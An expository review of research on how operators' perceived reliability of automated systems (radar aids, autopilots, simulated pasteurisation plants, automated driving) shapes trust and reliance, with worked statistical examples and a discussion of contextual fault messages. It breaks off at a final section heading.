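# Actual and perceived reliability in trust in automated systems, and how failures should be communicated

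## Reliability, trust and failure: the terms and the two claims

Automated systems keep aircraft level, hold ships on course, set routes for trains and pick out objects in images. In most of this work, a human operator supervises the system and can overrule it or take over from it. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked how operators decide when to rely on such a system and when to step in. The decision depends partly on how reliable the system is and partly on how reliable the operator believes it is, and the two often differ.

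Suppose a harbour office uses an aid that labels radar echoes as vessels or clutter, and the aid is right 95 per cent of the time. In a shift with 200 echoes, about 10 labels are wrong. An operator who checks all 200 repeats the whole job by hand. One who checks none passes on 10 errors, and one who checks 40 at random catches 2 on average. Now suppose 8 of the 10 errors are among the 40 echoes that arrive in heavy rain, and the other 2 are among the 160 that arrive in calm weather. The aid's overall accuracy is still 95 per cent, but an operator who knows it makes more errors in rain can check those 40 echoes and catch 8 errors, with the same effort as checking 40 at random.

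### What counts as reliable

Actual reliability is the share of occasions on which a system does its task correctly under the conditions in which people use it. Nobody can observe it directly, so manufacturers and regulators rely on measured reliability, an estimate from tests or records that holds for the conditions tested. If the harbour aid labels 95 of 100 test echoes correctly, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 89 to 98 per cent. A test only in calm weather would give about 99 per cent, which is accurate for calm weather but too high for the harbour. Actual reliability can also change while the machine stays the same. In a season when half the echoes come in rain, it drops to about 89 per cent.

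Perceived reliability is the operator's estimate of how often the system is correct. It may come from experience, the manual or what colleagues say.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, separate two facets of reliability, running without mechanical failure and consistently making correct decisions. They call the second competence. Their case is Automated Route Setting, which has run on parts of the British railway for several decades. It reads the timetable, sets routes and decides which of several late trains goes first. Such a system could run all year without a fault and still keep holding an express behind a slow freight train. The signallers who supervise it rarely switch it off, but they often step in to force or block a single decision. They have to rely on experience to judge when to intervene, because the system does not show which route it will set next.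 Actual reliability, as defined above, includes both freedom from mechanical failure and competence.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the attitude that a system will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that researchers still use as a starting point. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its output. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived reliability is one of these beliefs.

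Whether operators use automation depends on more than whether they trust it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more trouble than doing the task by hand. Operators may also use automation they do not trust. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which Balfe and colleagues recount, participants turned to automation of low reliability when faults made the plant too much to manage manually. An observer who saw only whether the automation was on would conclude that the first operator distrusted it and that these participants trusted it, and could be wrong in both cases.

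Some researchers do not separate perceived reliability from trust. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe a model in which trust is the perceived probability that the system will work in a given situation. Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing, and Error Bias on Trust*, notes that some studies of automated driving use perceived reliability as a proxy for trust. This is convenient because a percentage is far easier to compare with a machine's record than an attitude is, but it leaves out the person's goals and vulnerability. Two people may both estimate that an aid is 95 per cent reliable, but if one is sorting holiday photographs and the other is clearing aircraft to land, they need not feel the same about handing over the task. Dzindolet and colleagues add that, whether or not the estimate is treated as trust itself, it does not predict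 use directly, because people compare it with a standard, above all their own performance. An operator who believes that the aid is right 95 times in 100, and that he is right 98 times, has a reason to work by hand.

### What trust rests on, and how to judge it

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. For the harbour aid, the log of 190 correct labels shows its performance. Its process is to compare echoes between successive sweeps, a comparison that rain disturbs. A line in the manual restricting the aid to vessels over ten metres concerns its purpose.

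People draw inferences from one kind of information to another. Someone who understands the process can expect trouble in rain before the first wet day, while someone with only the log has to wait for one. Trust also doesn't have to begin with a track record. A new operator has no history with the machine but may well have its manual, and Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust based on it. They also argue, from studies of trust between people, that trust with a single basis is more fragile than trust with several.

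Most of this work studied novices running simulated industrial plants in laboratories. Balfe and colleagues instead observed experienced rail operators in four signalling centres and gave them a questionnaire about trust. Understanding of the automation was the strongest dimension, ahead of reliability and competence. That fits the idea that process matters, but it may also reflect the setting. A safety-critical signalling system has to be very reliable before anyone installs it, so users have less to disagree about when they rate its reliability.

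Lee and See use calibration, resolution and specificity to judge whether trust is appropriate. The illustrations that follow put trust and the system's capability on the same scale of 0 to 100, which simplifies trust, since trust is an attitude.

Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. If an aid is right 95 times in 100, trust of 99 out of 100 is overtrust and trust of 80 is distrust.

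Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If three aids are right 95, 80 and 60 times in 100 and an operator's trust in them is 82, 80 and 78 out of 100, resolution is low, because a 35-point range in capability corresponds to only a 4-point range in trust.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator's trust has low functional specificity if it is 90 for all vessels when the aid correctly labels 99 of 100 large ships but only 70 of 100 small boats. It has low temporal specificity if it stays at 95 in all weathers when the aid's actual reliability is 99 in calm and 80 in rain.

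The operator whose estimate stays at 95 in all weather is exactly right about the average over the shift, but has no reason to check the rain echoes more than the others, and so may not check the ones that most need it.

Current writing on calibration sometimes assesses trust without comparing it with the system's actual reliability. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, say that calibration requires an accurate and continuously updated perception of a system's reliability. However, their proposed guideline for interpreting a trust questionnaire treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a hint of overtrust. The guideline draws on surveys of 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition and biometric payment. The respondents had not used the systems in the study, and nobody compared their answers with an error rate. The guideline may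 be a sensible early warning, but it cannot show a mismatch between trust and reliability, because complete trust in a system that never failed would be well calibrated.

### Misuse and disuse

The usual terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and it can promote both misuse and disuse among the system's users.

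Judging whether an operator relies on an aid too much (misuse) or too little (disuse) requires a standard. Dzindolet and colleagues use rational choice, by which an operator should rely on an aid when doing so brings larger gains or smaller losses than ignoring it. Some researchers use a simpler count. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), on undersea threat detection, defines misuse as the share of the aid's wrong cues that people accept and disuse as the share of its correct cues that they reject. These standards can conflict. If an operator gets 80 cases in 100 right unaided and cannot tell the aid's good labels from its bad ones, always following an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time is better than working unaided. The simpler count would still record 100 per cent misuse, because the operator accepts every wrong cue.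 It shows how many of the aid's errors got through, but it does not prove that the operator chose badly.

People sometimes rely on automated aids too much (misuse) and sometimes too little (disuse). In an experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues report, participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second, and saw an aid's answer before giving their own. Their error rate was 27 per cent when the aid was wrong and 13 per cent when it was right, which the researchers read as more misuse than disuse. In related experiments, participants saw the aid's answer only after giving their own, and at the end they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81 per cent still chose their own answers. The comparison is loose because answering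 each picture is a different task from making a single choice at the end, but it suggests that the timing of advice can affect which error people make.

### Ways of failing

A failure mode is a particular way a system can fail, with its own cause, signs and consequences. Rain clutter is one failure mode of the harbour aid, and a dead radar receiver is another.

In a breakdown, some part stops working. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening, then ran aground.

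Equipment can produce a wrong output even when nothing in it is broken. Dzindolet and colleagues open with the example of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon near Cali. The flight management computer listed a beacon at Bogotá first among the matches, and the crew selected it out of habit. The computer turned the aircraft towards Bogotá, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Whether the fault lay with the computer, its database or the crew is debatable, but no hardware test would have found it.

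A system may also operate outside the conditions its designers provided for. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) describes how a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. The engine had a fault, but the autopilot worked as designed up to the edge of its range.

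The distinction matters because these failures show different signs. A self-test can often detect a breakdown, but a wrong output may look just like a right one. Operators can sometimes tell from the conditions that a system will be operating outside its design limits, as with the harbour aid in rain, provided somebody has told them what those limits are. Any of these failures can become a silent failure, which the system does not report or reports so weakly that the operator is unlikely to notice.

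### The two claims

One claim is that trust depends on both actual and perceived reliability. In the simplest version, actual reliability determines how often the system errs, the errors that the operator notices or hears about shape perceived reliability, and perceived reliability affects trust, which influences whether the operator relies on the system. A sceptic can object that "both" is then redundant, because actual reliability affects trust only through what the operator perceives. A weak form of the claim survives this objection, because the system's record is one source of those perceptions. The strong form would require trust to change with the system's errors even when the operator's stated estimate of its reliability stayed the same. Experiments can separate actual from perceived reliability by changing either the system or what people hear about it while keeping the other constant.

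Reliance also affects trust. Lee and See point out that operators who distrust a system tend not to use it, and so learn little that could change their minds. They can watch automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, work only while they rely on it. High trust can also be a problem, because people who trust a system tend to monitor it less, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

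The other claim, about design, is that a system should make its failure modes apparent in context. This requires a contextual fault message, meaning information about what has failed, what the failure affects in the current task, what still works and what to do. The familiar alternative is the threshold alarm, which is a light, sound or message that comes on when one measured quantity crosses a set limit. Researchers distinguish two habits that threshold alarms encourage. Compliance means taking the required action when the alarm sounds, and reliance on silence means assuming that all is well because no alarm sounds.

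Norman supplies much of the reasoning behind the design claim. He blames accidents with automation on poor feedback, and he criticises instruments that each sound a buzzer at a single threshold. His best example is a fuel leak that a flight crew reported in 1987. The autopilot compensated for the growing imbalance by turning the control wheel, in plain view of the crew, but nobody remarked on it until the second officer noticed an odd reading on a fuel gauge. Norman suggests that a human co-pilot would have mentioned having to correct more and more. The crew already had the data, but nothing drew their attention to it and showed what it meant for the flight. Norman's evidence is a handful of incidents and two thought experiments. He does not compare cockpits with and without such feedback, and he concedes, about presenting feedback properly, that "we do not yet know how to do it".

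Both claims concern the operator's estimate of the system's reliability. Suppose the operator notices 2 of the 10 errors in the harbour shift. Perceived reliability is then 99 per cent, while actual reliability is 95. If the system reports 8 of the 10, the estimate falls to 96, and if each report also records rain, the operator can start to keep separate estimates for wet and dry weather. A designer has few other ways to influence that estimate. Lee and See list some, including training, simpler algorithms and displays of past performance in different situations. Most of these show how the system usually behaves, while a fault message concerns the case the operator is handling.

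Reporting more faults does not necessarily make people's estimates of a system's reliability more accurate. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes that people often underestimate imperfect automation, possibly because they expected it to be perfect. Repeated fault reports without explanation could lower their estimates further. Explanation may help. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The More You Know*, found that giving people open information before they used an automated driving system prevented the temporary drop in trust that otherwise followed malfunctions. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) explains why context might correct errors in both directions. An operator who can see the grounds for a piece of advice can accept a sound recommendation from a system with a poor record and reject a bad one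 from a system with a good record. This argument assumes that operators keep checking the grounds, which they have less reason to do after a long run of correct advice.

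## How people estimate how reliable a system is

Perceived reliability starts from an expectation. A new operator in the harbour office has some idea of what radar aids can do, and may get a reliability figure from the manual or a colleague. The operator then adjusts this estimate after seeing the aid succeed and fail. Even someone who watches carefully and reasons well can still get it wrong, because a good system fails so rarely that a few shifts include too few failures for an accurate estimate.

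### What a short run of uses can show

Suppose the aid labels 95% of echoes correctly, its errors occur at random, and the operator checks every label. The chance that 20 labels in a row are correct is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If 100 operators each use the aid 20 times, about 36 will see no errors.

Operators who see no failures in 20 uses have weaker evidence of reliability than they may think. An aid that fails 14 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 20 uses without a failure. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 20 faultless uses therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent. An operator needs 59 faultless uses in a row to lower that limit to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent.

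Real failures also cluster. In the harbour shift described earlier, the aid made 2 errors on 160 echoes in calm weather and 8 on 40 echoes in rain. At those rates, an operator has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no failure in the first 20 uses if they all happen in calm weather, but only about a 1 per cent chance if they all happen in rain. Two operators could therefore form different estimates of the same aid's reliability.

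Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief with new evidence, shows how to combine a prior expectation with a system's record of successes and failures. If an operator starts with a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then after s successes in n uses the operator should expect the next use to succeed with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes in 20 uses, that probability is 21/22, or about 95 per cent. This equals the success rate after adding one success and one failure to the record.

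| Failures seen in 20 uses | Share of operators | Estimate from a plain count | Estimate from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 100% | 95% |
| 1 | 38% | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | 19% | 90% | 86% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 85% or less | 82% or less |

All these operators have used the same aid, which is right 95 per cent of the time. Those who saw no failures and reasoned from a uniform prior estimate its reliability almost exactly, but only by luck. Across all the operators, the uniform prior gives an average estimate of 91 per cent, which is too low because under this prior the aid is initially as likely to be bad as good.

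A reliability figure in the manual can replace that assumption, and its effect depends on how much weight the operator gives it. For example, the manual might list the aid as 95 per cent reliable, and the aid might then fail in 4 of its first 20 uses. If both calculate correctly, an operator who gives the manual as much weight as 100 uses of his own will estimate 92.5 per cent, and one who gives it the weight of 2 uses will estimate about 81 per cent.

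### How people's estimates move

People's estimates of a system's reliability can rise and fall with its actual reliability and still be too high or too low. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) therefore assesses both people's sensitivity to reliability and their calibration.

Hutchinson, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* and a companion paper, tracked people's estimates of an automated aid's reliability after every use. Across three experiments, a total of 260 undergraduates classified vessels on a chart display. For each vessel, they gave their own answer, saw the aid's advice, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer, so they could see every error the aid made. They also set a slider to show how likely they thought the aid was to classify the next vessel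 correctly.

In the companion paper, the aid was right 90 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent for the other over the first 40 vessels. Its accuracy then changed to 75 per cent for both groups, without warning, for the remaining 80. Participants underestimated the aid's reliability at first. After the change, both groups' estimates moved towards 75 per cent without reaching it, so participants were sensitive to reliability but not well calibrated.

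A uniform prior could account for some of the early underestimation. After 7 correct answers in 8, it gives an estimate of 80 per cent instead of 87.5. But once the better aid has been right 36 times in 40, the prior lowers the estimate by only about two points, so it cannot explain a large shortfall by then. The slider may also have pulled estimates towards the middle, because it went back to 50 per cent before every judgement.

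The other two experiments changed reliability more sharply. In one, the aid's reliability switched between 95 and 55 per cent every 40 vessels for two groups and stayed at 75 per cent for a third. In the other, the researchers told participants that the aid had been 90 per cent reliable in the past. It performed at that level for 40 vessels, dropped to 70, 50 or 30 per cent for the next 40, and then returned to 90. Hutchinson and colleagues found that people who had experienced a period of low reliability gave lower estimates of the aid's reliability when it was performing well again.

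Participants accepted advice more often when they rated the aid above themselves. But among those who started with the 60 per cent aid, acceptance followed the aid's actual reliability more closely than it followed the estimates they gave on the slider. Stated estimates are therefore an imperfect measure of what operators have learned, perhaps because people learn more about an aid than they can express as a percentage, or because the slider adds errors of its own.

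The clearest departure from the simple Bayesian rule above, which gives every past use the same weight, was a recency effect. Estimates fell immediately after incorrect advice, and by more than a single error in a long record would justify. Researchers later fitted seven learning rules to the judgements of 240 of these students. A Bayesian rule of this kind best described at most 9 per cent of the students with a clear result in any condition.

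A rule that psychologists call the delta rule did better. It moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, counting a success as 100 per cent and a failure as 0. Suppose an operator has seen 20 successes and estimates reliability at 95 per cent. If the fraction is one fifth, one failure lowers the estimate to 76 per cent, and the next success raises it to 81. The same failure lowers the Bayesian operator's estimate from 95 to 91 per cent. The delta-rule estimate drops further but recovers faster, returning to 95 per cent after 7 successes, while the Bayesian estimate needs 17.

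A version with two speeds described people's estimates best overall, in seven of the eight conditions. In this model, a person keeps one estimate that changes slowly and another that changes quickly. They answer from the slow one unless the two differ widely, which suggests that the aid has changed. Individuals varied a lot, however. Some participants seemed to revise their estimates only in occasional jumps, and some did not seem to learn at all, especially when the drop in reliability was small.

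Giving extra weight to recent events can be sensible. If rain has just set in over the harbour, the last five labels are a better guide to the aid's current reliability than the previous 500, and an operator who averages over all of them will be slow to notice a change. But the habit did not help these participants from one vessel to the next. They had no way of knowing that the experimenters had fixed the number of correct answers in each block, for example at 6 in every 8. After an error on the first vessel of such a block, 6 of the remaining 7 answers had to be correct, so the aid was more likely to be right just when participants rated it lower.

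### When nobody reveals the right answer

Outside the laboratory, operators often do not learn whether the system was right. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) studied this situation, but measured ratings of trust instead of estimates of reliability. Participants saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and had to say which colour covered more of it. The split was 51 to 49, so the task was hard. An aid gave its recommendation beforehand. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for 53 people and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for 45 others, in steps of ten points. Participants were told that accuracy might vary, but received no feedback on their own answers or the aid's.

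Trust in the deteriorating aid stayed high for a while and then declined. Trust in the improving aid also declined, up to the block in which the aid was perfect. Yet that group's answers became more accurate as the aid did, so participants were probably using its advice at least some of the time even as they reported trusting it less.

The researchers suggest that a bad start may have done damage that later performance could not repair. They also mention that participants may not have noticed the improvement. This is plausible because, without feedback, the main evidence against the aid is that it disagrees with what the person saw. Suppose someone judges the colours correctly 60 per cent of the time, and his errors are unrelated to the aid's. An aid that guesses will agree with him 50 per cent of the time, and a perfect aid will agree with him 60 per cent of the time, a difference of only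 ten points. If he counts each disagreement as the aid's error, he will estimate that a perfect aid is right 60 per cent of the time. For someone who is right 90 per cent of the time, agreement rises from 50 to 90 per cent, which is much easier to notice.

This would fit another of their results, that the aid's reliability influenced trust more when participants were more confident in their own ability. If the more confident participants were also more skilled, they had better evidence of how reliable the aid was.

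In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid whose reliability started at 70 per cent, rose to 100 per cent in three steps and stayed there. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that automation should be about 70 per cent reliable before people start using it. That figure deserves some caution because they recruited the second group separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two starting points. In the first block, this group also trusted its 70 per cent aid less than the earlier group had trusted a 50 per cent one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people recognised a useful aid from the start.

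### Errors on easy cases

Operators can best judge an aid on cases they find easy, because they know the answer without help. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested the effects of errors on such cases. In their first experiment, people searched for targets with an aid that missed some, either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, the aid erred on difficult trials for everyone, and for some people it also made either misses or false alarms on easy trials. Errors on easy trials made people trust the aid less and disagree with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

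One explanation is that people notice errors on easy cases and overlook errors on hard ones, so they notice more of an aid's errors when it fails on easy cases. Another is that people generalise from easy cases to hard ones. If a colleague mistook a large ferry in clear weather for clutter, one would hesitate to ask him about a faint echo in a squall, because the second task is harder for people. The same inference can be wrong for a machine. The aid compares successive sweeps, so a ferry at anchor and a faint moving echo may pose quite different problems for it, and a failure on the first may reveal little about how it will perform on the second.

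*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found a similar pattern, although it too measured trust. In 40 trials, people had to pick out an image they had seen before. Their trust fell somewhat more after the aid made an error when they had got the answer right by themselves, but the difference was only marginally significant.

### What people are told

Operators hear about a system's reliability before they see much of its performance, and the wording could matter. "Right 95 times in 100" and "wrong 5 times in 100" mean the same thing, but research on risk has often found that people react more strongly to the version that mentions losses.

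Li looked for such a framing effect in a driving simulator with 30 participants. An automated car approached a foggy junction, reported whether a pedestrian was there and suggested braking or driving on. Its reports were correct 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Before each of 16 drives, participants read a sentence about the system for five seconds. In the 75 per cent group, the sentence said the system had either a relatively high chance of success or a relatively low chance of failure.

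The wording made no significant difference to perceived reliability or to trust. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.56 after the negative wording and 3.47 after the positive one, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one usually expected. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because the sample was small and the analysis of trust treated all 480 drives as separate observations instead of comparing each person's responses under the two wordings, which makes small differences within a person harder to detect. The experiment also used phrases rather than numbers, so it does not show how people would respond to "95 per cent reliable" compared with "5 per cent failures".

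Actual reliability had a much larger effect in the same experiment. Perceived reliability averaged about 4.3, 3.7 and 3.0 on the five-point scale in the three groups. But participants with more reliable systems also read more favorable descriptions of them. The perfect system's chances of success were described as "absolutely high", and those of the system that was right half the time as "low". Li also told participants that each drive used a different system from a different supplier, which gave them a reason not to judge a system by earlier drives. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of what participants observed from the effect of what they read.

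Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told members of the public how accurate a machine-learning model had been in tests, then let them see how accurate it was in use. Both figures affected people's trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on the accuracy they later observed.

### Estimates that move when reliability does not

People who see the same record may not read it in the same way, although the phrase "observed accuracy" suggests that they will. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, cite the 2019 result as a reason to use people's accuracy estimates as an indirect measure of trust, but their own experiments show that these estimates can drift from a system's actual accuracy. They held a simulated AI system at exactly 80 per cent accuracy and asked people to estimate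 it after each of three rounds.

In the first experiment, 107 people checked a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs, 30 photographs to a round. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. Half were told that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and a 45-second pause made this believable, but the system did not change. By the third round, people thought the system was less accurate than in the first.

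In the second and third experiments, the system classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each classification. Here, participants' estimates of the system's reliability rose over the rounds, both among 144 online workers who all saw the passages in the same order and among 94 computer science students for whom the order varied.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of feedback. They argue that correcting a misplaced box draws attention to a plain mistake, whereas choosing the most relevant words is a matter of opinion and may make people more inclined to agree with the system. Their results only partly support this explanation. In the text experiments, estimates also rose among people who gave no feedback, so giving feedback cannot be the whole cause. The tasks also differed in other ways, including the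 number of items and the list of words that accompanied each answer.

The abstract claims more than the first experiment supports when it reports that giving feedback on objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. An earlier study by the same team had found this, but in the larger comparison, people who corrected boxes did not differ significantly from the others in trust or in their accuracy estimates (p = 0.050 for the estimates, which the researchers count as not significant), though they more often said that the system had got worse. The firmer finding is that perceived accuracy fell in one task and rose in another, although every participant saw the same share of errors throughout.

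### Errors that stay hidden

Everything so far assumes that operators find out about at least some errors. A hidden error looks like a success, and a sensible operator will count it as one. If an aid fails 5 times in 20 and all 5 failures stay hidden, the Bayesian rule still gives 21/22. The operator's experience is the same as with a perfect aid, so no method of learning from that experience can lower the estimate, and the hidden errors actually raise it.

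When people notice only some of a system's errors, they overestimate its reliability, and more experience does not correct this. The harbour operator, for example, noticed 2 errors in 10. After 2,000 uses with 100 errors, 20 of them noticed, the operator still estimates the reliability at 99 per cent. The usual statistical margin now runs only from about 98.5 to 99.4 per cent, so the operator is very sure of the estimate, but the actual reliability is 95 per cent.

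People are also more likely to discover some errors than others. If the harbour aid labels clutter as a vessel, someone may send a launch and find open water. But if it labels a small boat as clutter and the boat passes without incident, the office may never find out. Operators could therefore estimate fairly well how often the aid raises a false alarm, but greatly overestimate how well it finds boats.

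In Lee and See's example, the ship *Royal Majesty* sailed off course for a day after its navigation system malfunctioned. If the officers took each uneventful hour as a sign that the system was working, the delay in discovering the malfunction would have made them trust the system more.

Operators who understand how a system works can still lower their estimate of its reliability without learning of an error, as with the harbour aid in rain. But they are predicting failures from their causes, and can only do this for failure modes that somebody has thought of.

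A gradual loss of reliability is even harder to notice, because the operator must detect a change in the error rate. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people monitored aids that started at 75 or 90 per cent reliability and lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without an alert. The researchers define the detection threshold as the loss at which half the participants would have reported a failure within a given number of trials, up to 100.

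A small drop in reliability is hard to detect by counting errors. An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time makes 10 errors in 100 uses on average, and one that has slipped to 85 per cent makes 15. Suppose an operator sees every error, counts perfectly and reports a fault at the fifteenth. Over 100 uses, this operator detects the drop 54 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 7 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. If the operator learns of only one error in five, they can expect to learn of 2 errors from the sound aid and 3 from the degraded one.

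## How actual and perceived reliability each affect trust

Actual reliability can affect trust only through what the operator perceives. This does not establish how much of the effect depends on the operator's estimate of reliability, or whether changing that estimate alone would change trust.

If two groups see a system perform identically but trust it differently, its performance cannot be the cause of the difference. When researchers vary the system's reliability instead, they can measure perceived reliability and trust, then use mediation analysis to work out how much of the change in trust is associated with a change in perceived reliability.

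### What a mediation analysis measures

Suppose researchers give one group of harbour operators an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time and another group an aid that is right 75 per cent of the time. On a scale of 0 to 100, trust averages 80 with the better aid and 60 with the worse one, so the total effect is 20 points. The operators' estimates of reliability average 90 and 75 per cent, a difference of 15 points. Within each group, people whose estimate is one point higher report 0.8 points more trust. Perceived reliability therefore accounts for 15 × 0.8 = 12 of the 20 points. The other 8 are the direct effect of actual reliability, which the operators' estimates do not explain.

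If participants were assigned their aids at random, the differences of 20 and 15 points are effects of the aid. The figure of 0.8 is only a correlation, because participants formed their own estimates of reliability. People who like computers may rate both reliability and trust highly, or trust may raise the reliability estimate rather than result from it. Either would make perceived reliability seem to affect trust more than it does.

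Poor measurement has the opposite effect. If half the variation in the estimates is random error, perhaps because a slider is hard to set precisely, the 0.8 will shrink to 0.4. The same analysis will then attribute 6 points to perceived reliability and 14 to a direct effect. A remaining direct effect is therefore weak evidence that errors change trust without changing the operator's estimate.

### Faults in a simulated dairy

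The best-known experiments on trust in automation used a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. In *Trust in Automation, Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) had students run the plant, aiming to pasteurise as much of the milk as possible. Milk flows from a vat through a heater to a valve, which sends properly heated milk to the output vat, burnt milk to waste, and milk that is too cool back to the start. The operator adjusts the heating by hand, and can either set the pump rate or leave it to an automatic controller.

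Muir and Moray gave the pump two kinds of fault. A control fault made it run at a different rate from the one requested, and a display fault made the screen show the wrong rate. Each fault could be absent, constant or randomly variable, so the combinations made nine plants.

Both kinds of fault lowered trust. Trust grew from run to run when the pump worked properly or its error was constant, but not when the error varied, and variable errors reduced trust more than larger constant ones did. An operator who learns that a pump always delivers 10 per cent too much can ask for 18.2 litres a second to get 20, but can't correct this way for an error that keeps changing. Distrust also spread to other functions of the faulty subsystem, though not to independent ones.

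The display faults are useful here because they change what the operator sees without affecting how the pump works. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020), who is not the Lee of Lee and See, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment twice, first with 12 male students and then with 12 engineering students of both sexes. After excluding students whose plants had crashed, Jieun Lee analysed data from nine people in the first experiment and ten in the second.

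In both experiments, a randomly varying display lowered overall trust in the pump. Average trust fell from 83 to 75 out of 100 in the first experiment. In the second, it fell from 84 to 75, judging by the means for the nine plants, although the text of the thesis gives 88 and 84. Control faults had no significant effect on overall trust in either experiment, even though a pump that always delivered 10 per cent too much reduced the students' scores. Average trust was still four to six points lower with that pump than with one without faults, and with so few participants, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

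The second experiment also measured trust in the pump's control alone. This averaged 81 with an accurate display and 69 with an erratic one, although the pump behaved the same way in both cases. Participants may have blamed the pump for mistakes on the screen. In interviews after the first experiment, nine of the 12 students knew that something was wrong but could not tell control errors from display errors.

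This is good evidence that trust follows what operators perceive. It is a weaker test of perceived reliability alone, because a display that misreports the pump rate is itself a fault, and an operator is right to trust the whole pump system less because of it.

### Trust from one run to the next

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, tracked trust over time in a similar plant. Small pump faults had little effect on trust. Large ones lowered it more, and it took longer to recover. When a fault continued, trust fell and then gradually but only partly recovered while the fault was still present.

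They described these changes with a time-series equation, which predicts each value in a sequence partly from the values before it. In simplified notation:

T(t) = φT(t−1) + a₁P(t) + a₂P(t−1) + b₁F(t) + b₂F(t−1) + e(t)

- T(t) is trust after run t, and T(t−1) is trust after the run before.
- φ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of earlier trust that carries over.
- P is how well the plant performed, in the current run and the previous one. The weights a₁ and a₂ set how strongly each affects trust.
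- F is the size of the fault in the same two runs, with weights b₁ and b₂.
- e(t) is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

In an invented example that leaves out the other terms, φ is 0.6 and a fault lowers trust by 20 points in the run where it occurs. If the fault occurs in only one run, trust is 20 points below normal in that run, then 12, 7 and 4 points below in the next three. If the fault continues, trust is 20 points below normal after one run, 32 after two and 39 after three, and it levels off at 50 points below. Operators can therefore differ in how much they trust the same plant because they have had different histories with it.

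With these numbers, trust cannot recover while the fault lasts. With different numbers, it could recover through P, if operators learn to work around the fault and production improves, or through b₂, if people react strongly when a fault arrives and much less as it continues.

The equation has no term for perceived reliability. P and F describe what the plant did, and the operator's beliefs enter only through earlier trust. A close fit would show that trust follows the plant's behaviour with some delay, but not whether the plant's behaviour affects trust by changing the operator's estimate of its reliability.

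Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a related equation to data from 16 people in a driving simulator. In the equation, trust each second depended on trust a second earlier, a steady drift, and whether the car was in a construction zone. The automation never made an error, though the participants did not know this in advance. Among the nine people the model fitted well, trust still tended to fall in construction zones, while perceived risk and mental workload rose.

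Actual reliability cannot explain those falls in trust, because it was 100 per cent throughout. The drivers may have expected the car to be less reliable around roadworks, or they may have thought it just as reliable but worried more about hitting a worker. Jeevanandam and Jain did not ask for estimates of reliability, so their experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Their model was better at describing trust than at predicting it. They fitted it to the first half of the drive for each of seven people, and its typical error in the second half was below ten points out of 100 for only three of them.

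### Aids that differ in reliability

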